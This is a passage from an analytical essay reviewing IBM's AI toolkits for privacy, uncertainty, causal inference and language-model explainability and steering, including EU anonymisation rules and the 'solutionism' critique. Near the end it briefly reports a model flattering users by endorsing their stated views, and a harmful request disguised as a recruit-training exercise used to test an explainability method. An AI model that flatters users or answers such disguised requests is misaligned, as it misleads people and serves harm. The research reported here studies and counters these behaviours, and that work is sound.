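Staab and colleagues, the ETH Zurich researchers who described the Dutch case, object that NCP does not measure what an attacker can learn. In their example, a medical attribute has four possible values. Patients with value 1 or 2 need medication, and patients with value 3 or 4 do not. An attacker can tell who needs medication if 1 is grouped with 2 and 3 with 4, but not if 1 is grouped with 4 and 2 with 3. Both groupings score 0.5 because each group covers two of the four values.

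If the hospital's model is meant to predict who needs medication, it requires the version that reveals this need, whatever ranges are chosen. The objection matters when the model has some other purpose. The hospital should then prefer the version that hides the need for medication, but NCP does not score that version any better.

The ETH team proposed measuring the success of attacks instead. In these attacks, the attacker has the coarsened records and a small set of complete ones, and tries to recover hidden attributes, link records from different sources or single out individuals. The team also built their own minimisation method, Privacy-aware Tree (PAT), which avoids splits that reveal personal attributes, whereas IBM's tree is based only on the model's predictions.

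PAT gave a better balance of accuracy and privacy than IBM's method, but the comparison was uneven. IBM's method took more than 24 hours on datasets that PAT handled in about a second, so the researchers limited it to trees ten levels deep and runs of two hours. They also trained new models on the coarsened data, whereas IBM designed its method for models that stay unchanged. The results are good evidence that IBM's method is slow on large datasets, but weaker evidence about how well it protects people when it can run in full.

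In one test on US census data, PAT reduced 196 possible attribute values to 34 and put everyone aged 20 to 63 in a single group. The error rate of a model that predicted employment rose by only 0.01. An attacker trying to recover the original values was wrong 23% of the time, close to the 27.5% error rate from always guessing the most common value.

Some people face a higher risk than those averages. The ETH attackers were considerably more accurate on the predictions they were most confident about. With one of PAT's settings, 44 of the 223,531 people each had a combination of values that nobody else shared. Better ranges can therefore reduce the average risk while leaving some people easy to single out. According to the 2025 survey, IBM's minimisation method has no specific model of privacy risk, and the field has no standard way to evaluate such methods.

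### Scoring synthetic records

A hospital could also train its model on synthetic records. This does not guarantee privacy, because a generator may produce near-copies of real patients' records. The ai-privacy-toolkit's third module scores this risk in two ways, and both need a holdout set of real patient records that were not used to train the generator.

One method measures how close each real patient is to the nearest synthetic record. If patients used to build the generator are consistently closer than holdout patients, an attacker could tell the two groups apart. The other method finds the real patient nearest to each synthetic record. Its risk score is the share of synthetic records whose nearest patient is in the original data rather than the holdout set. If the two sets are the same size and the generator has not copied anyone, that share should be about half.

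Developers can use the same scores to check records from the anonymisation module, according to IBM Research. But both methods summarise a whole dataset in one number, so a few near-copies among thousands of synthetic records would hardly change the result.

### Is an anonymised model still personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a hospital that could prove its model was anonymous would be free to share it. Goldsteen and colleagues write that a model retrained on their anonymised data "no longer contains any personal data". IBM says more cautiously on the package page that anonymisation "may help exempt" a model from data protection obligations.

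The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has since taken a position closer to the cautious wording. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should judge them case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment must cover all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

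k-anonymity alone does not meet this standard, and neither does an average attack accuracy of 0.51. The EDPB states that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also refers authorities to a 2014 opinion that treats data as anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link their records or infer information about them. A group of 100 patients who all have melanoma would fail on inference.

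The toolkit can still help a hospital make its case. The opinion lists data minimisation, differential privacy, tests against attacks and documentation of the whole process among the things authorities may consider. It also allows less demanding tests when only employees can use a model than when the public can. If the evidence does not convince the authority that the hospital's measures were effective, the authority may conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

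In July 2026 the board adopted a draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. Once final, the guidelines would replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) explains that the court held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. If the same reasoning applies to models, a company that receives the hospital's anonymised model might be able to treat it as anonymous, while the hospital might not, because it still has the original records.

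## Who uses the toolkits, and do they reduce ethics to technical fixes?

Nearly all the public evidence about IBM's toolkits is about interest or use. Download counts and GitHub stars show interest in a package, while papers and research projects show that someone has used it. None of these shows that a hospital's model became safer, which would require comparing outcomes such as treatment errors or privacy breaches with and without the toolkit.

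### Downloads and releases

causallib has by far the largest count. pepy.tech's *causallib*, a 2026 tally of downloads from the Python package store PyPI, gives 15.4 million in total and 920,014 in the latest 30 days. pepy.tech's *causalml* gives a rival package 90,448 in 30 days, about a tenth as many.

causallib probably doesn't have ten times as many users. The tally includes automated systems that reinstall a package every time they test or run a program, and one busy system can account for thousands of downloads a day. Version 0.10.0 made up 99.9% of causallib's downloads in the latest quarter, and no other version reached 700. causalml's newest version had only 32.5%. Part of the difference is that causallib's users have had longer to upgrade. Even so, analysts on long projects often stay with the version they started with, so causallib's figures look more like a few automated systems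 than a large community.

Release records are a better guide to whether a hospital could rely on a package. Version 0.10.0 of causallib, released on 6 April 2025, added a module for filtering out patients who violate positivity, the problem Shimoni's team met in the arthritis data, according to the release notes on ecosyste.ms. The developers have tested the package on Python 3.10, 3.11 and 3.12. The notes also show that keeping such a package running takes work. In February 2023 the developers restricted causallib to older versions of scikit-learn because of a problem with newer ones, and they did not announce that they had adapted it to newer versions until July 2024.

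UQ360 is in worse condition. It has had three releases, the latest numbered 0.2, and IBM lists support only for Python 3.7, which Python's maintainers stopped updating in June 2023. The upload record for version 0.2 lists software from 2021, so the release probably dates from around then. The first installation method on the page points to IBM's internal server. The page still links to an online demonstration, but it is so old that the link is weak evidence that the demonstration works. A hospital would have to run a version of Python that no longer gets security fixes, or test whether UQ360 works on a newer one. These problems make the range of methods praised in the Fraunhofer survey in 2022 less useful.

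diffprivlib, one of the two privacy packages, had 820 stars and 197 forks (copies that other developers make to work on) in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its latest release, 0.6.6, runs on Python 3 and dates from 2025 or later, judging by the software IBM used to upload it. IBM claims on PyPI that the library has "hundreds of citations, stars, forks and deployments" but names none of the deployments.

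The ai-privacy-toolkit has a much smaller audience. Cloudsmith's package catalogue shows 160 downloads a week, no other projects that depend on it, and a latest release, 0.2.1, that was already two years old. The US standards agency NIST lists the toolkit's data minimisation part among its privacy resources, but IBM contributed that entry, *AI-Minimization-Toolkit* (2020), and it gives no date for any later check.

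### Documented uses

The best account of causallib in use comes from its main developer, Ehud Karavani, in an interview for Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causal Inference for Drug Repurposing & CausalLib*. When Karavani joined IBM's healthcare group as a student, around 2017, his colleagues were already estimating treatment effects, copying code from one project to the next and adjusting it each time. He combined this code into one package, which the group used internally before IBM agreed to publish it. In his own research, he searches health records and insurance claims for new uses for existing drugs. The interview is good evidence that IBM's researchers used the library for real medical questions, but it doesn't establish that patients received better drugs as a result.

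According to IBM Research, three European Union projects supported and collaborated on the ai-privacy-toolkit: iToBoS, on detecting melanoma; CyberKit4SME, on security for small businesses; and NEMECYS, on the security of medical devices. Two others, AI4Media and FLUIDOS, partly funded diffprivlib. This support shows that public funders thought the tools worth developing, but it is weaker evidence of whether clinics or small businesses kept using them after the grants ended.

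There is little evidence that IBM's commercial products contain the toolkits. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022), a survey of ways to measure AI risk, lists UQ360 and AI Privacy 360 as resources for measuring uncertainty and privacy risk. It cites an IBM product, Watson OpenScale, separately as a fairness tool, which doesn't show whether the product shares code with the toolkits.

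### From tables to text

IBM designed these toolkits mainly for models that use tabular data. UQ360's interval measures, such as coverage, require numerical values, k-anonymity requires a list of identifying columns, and causallib requires a table of characteristics, treatments and outcomes. A doctor's letter provides none of these, and the patient's job or home town may appear anywhere in it. If a language model (a system that generates text) summarises the letter, the summary may be partly right, which coverage cannot measure.

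In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) describe a similar difficulty in explaining a model's output. An older model has separate inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a label or a number. A language model takes in and returns text, which can be divided into words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs, so developers must decide which of these units to explain in both the prompt and the answer.

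The older tools still work when a language model is used for a task that older models performed, such as classification. If it sorts medical notes into "possible sepsis" and "no sign of sepsis" and gives a probability for each, UQ360's calibration measures apply as they would to any classifier. An analyst could also use a language model to extract the severity of each illness from the notes and include it as a confounder in causallib, although any mistakes in the extraction would affect the estimate.

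IBM Research said it was looking into extending the ai-privacy-toolkit to language models. A separate IBM tool, READI, finds personal information in unstructured documents and is meant partly for preparing training data.

IBM has also issued two new "360" toolkits for language models. In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), which Wei and colleagues described in November 2025, shows which parts of a prompt led to an answer. One of its methods removes parts of the prompt and measures how much the answer changes. It starts with large units such as sentences and then splits the important ones into smaller parts, which reduces the number of times the model has to run. Another method changes a few words of the prompt until the answer differs in a chosen way, for example by contradicting the original answer.

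A third method, Token Highlighter, uses the model's internal calculations to score each part of the prompt. Wei and colleagues tried it on a request for advice on causing physical harm, presented as a training exercise for recruits. The sentence containing the request scored 0.190, while the two that set the scene scored 0.152 and 0.136.

The other new toolkit is AI Steerability 360. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defines steering as light, deliberate control of a model's behaviour. Developers can change the prompt, the model's weights, its internal activity while it runs, or the way it picks words. In one example, the team collected pairs of answers, one that flattered the user's opinion and one that didn't. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the flattering and unflattering answers, and used it to steer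 the model away from flattery. The model then stopped endorsing a view the user had just expressed.

Steering can also do damage. When the team steered a small model to pay more attention to its instructions, it followed them better up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, it followed them less well, and the quality of its answers fell further.

IBM demonstrated both toolkits at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, in a session listed under Miehling and Wei and titled *Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360*. Neither replaces the three earlier toolkits, because neither is built to produce prediction intervals, anonymise records or estimate the effect of a drug. Natesan Ramamurthy and Varshney, who both worked on UQ360, have since moved on to language models with AI Steerability 360, while UQ360 has stayed at version 0.2.

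### The charge of solutionism

Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how to specify the behaviour a model should be steered towards, or who should specify it. Critics of ethics toolkits have long argued that software leaves out such questions.

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined how 27 AI ethics toolkits described ethics, the work it involved and who was supposed to do it. Sixteen of the toolkits came wholly or partly from technology companies. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many called for developers to consult the people a system might affect, but few explained how to find or involve them.

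The toolkits gave even less help to employees who lack power at work. If a data scientist at the hospital discovers that the model's 95% intervals contain only 80% of the oldest patients' actual stays, they may have no authority to delay the launch. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, had material on how employees could organise to gain influence over such decisions. Wong and colleagues connect this gap to earlier studies of practitioners. Madaio and colleagues (2020) found that pressure to release products fast discouraged staff from raising ethical concerns, and Rakova and colleagues (2021) found that companies' incentives often worked against dealing with problems early.

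Wong and colleagues call the underlying attitude solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem. They build on Selbst and colleagues (2019), who warned of "abstraction traps", in which designers leave out the parts of a social setting that determine whether a system is fair. Toolkits are especially prone to this because they have to work in many settings. The same interval measure can serve a hospital and a mortgage lender only because it contains nothing specific to either. Someone must then add the missing context, usually a developer who may not be trained to do so.

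The sample included AI Fairness 360 but none of the three later toolkits. This may be partly because the team searched in May and June 2021, just as UQ360 came out, and used phrases about ethics, values and fairness rather than uncertainty, privacy or causation. They also aimed for variety and say that their sample may not be representative. Whether their criticism applies to the later toolkits therefore has to be judged from what each one does.

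### How far the criticism fits each toolkit

UQ360 partly avoids reducing ethics to a technical fix, because IBM's guidance on presenting uncertainty takes into account the person who reads a prediction. But that person is usually a doctor or an analyst, and the guidance applies after a hospital or other organization has decided to use a model. It can help a doctor understand that a sepsis prediction is uncertain, though it gives patients no say in whether uncertain cases get more tests or wait longer.

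The criticism fits the privacy tools best. IBM's software turns the legal duty of data minimisation into a calculation that takes the model and its purpose as given. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the tool might have replaced citizenship with residency, but it could not have shown whether the tax authority should have been scoring families for fraud. The ETH Zurich team's technical objections also apply to NCP, the tool's privacy score.

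Wong and colleagues noticed that some toolkits define ethical conduct as compliance with the law. IBM promotes the ai-privacy-toolkit in a similar way, suggesting that anonymisation may exempt a model from data protection rules, which would benefit the organisation using the toolkit. Patients may benefit too, but an exemption could also remove some of their legal rights over the model, such as a right to have their data erased.

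causallib is chiefly a statistical package, and it would be odd to fault it for not helping employees to organise. Karavani's interview describes the expert work that the software leaves to its users. His team interviews doctors before looking at any data, and has learned that they can explain why they prescribe a drug much better than they can explain what determines a patient's recovery. He thinks a tool for preparing data would now help the field more than another package of methods. For causallib, the charge of solutionism applies less to the code than to IBM's decision to market it as part of trustworthy AI.

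causallib's diagnostic plots raise a different concern. Karavani says that the evaluation module grew out of a need to convince the people his team worked for. To persuade them that a causal model works, he says, "you need to market it". The plots do catch real errors, as they did in the arthritis study. But they may also persuade a hospital board to accept an estimate that a missing confounder has spoiled.

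### Replies to the critics

Toolkit developers can reply that they already admit these limits. The developers of AI Fairness 360 warn in its documentation that its measures "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Wong and colleagues credit such warnings but doubt they are enough, because a collection of tools still suggests that the answer is among them. The reply works better for causallib, whose developers name the decisions the user has to make, than for diffprivlib, where a restriction to research and education appears beside a claim of hundreds of deployments.

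Wong and colleagues write that their argument is "not a call to abandon toolkits altogether". They want toolkits to support non-technical work, help developers involve people without technical training, and treat ethics as something for groups to act on together. Some of this is clearly possible, since the developers of Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit in the sample, added explanations of abstraction traps to its user guide after Wong and colleagues had finished their analysis.

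Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, think instead that the field has too few practical tools. They suspect that some organisations favour broad principles over practical methods as a form of "ethicswashing", a show of commitment without action. They name UQ360 among the technical tools that measure particular qualities well but cover only a narrow part of trustworthiness. They propose scoring a whole AI system with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and a variant called TrustRank. But someone must first specify how the system's parts and the ethical requirements depend on one another and, for TrustRank, choose which parts to trust at the start. Wong and colleagues would probably see those choices as the main ethical work.

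Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM offer the most substantial defence of measurement. They compare a risk assessment to a home inspection. An organisation that buys a finished model may know nothing about how the vendor built it, but can still test its behaviour. They propose measuring accuracy and uncertainty, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack, and explainability. Standard measures would let buyers compare models and give regulators something definite to enforce. An outside assessor would be more objective than the company that built the model, but also more expensive.

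Piorkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a metric is at best a proxy for the quality that matters, and that every measurement discards information. A credit score, for example, may predict whether someone will repay a loan but leaves out much else about the applicant. Combining several metrics into one score discards still more. They therefore want assessors to use several measures alongside evidence that can't be quantified.

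This is a good answer to the claim that measurement distracts from ethics, as long as someone outside the development team sees the results and can act on them. A patients' group or a regulator could base a specific complaint on the 80% coverage figure for the oldest patients. But UQ360 gives that figure to the developer, and the software doesn't require the hospital to publish it. For hiring software, a New York City law requires an independent bias audit and publication of the results, though Piorkowski and colleagues point out that it sets no threshold the software must meet. A health regulator could similarly require coverage figures for every age group, but it would still have to decide the minimum acceptable coverage.
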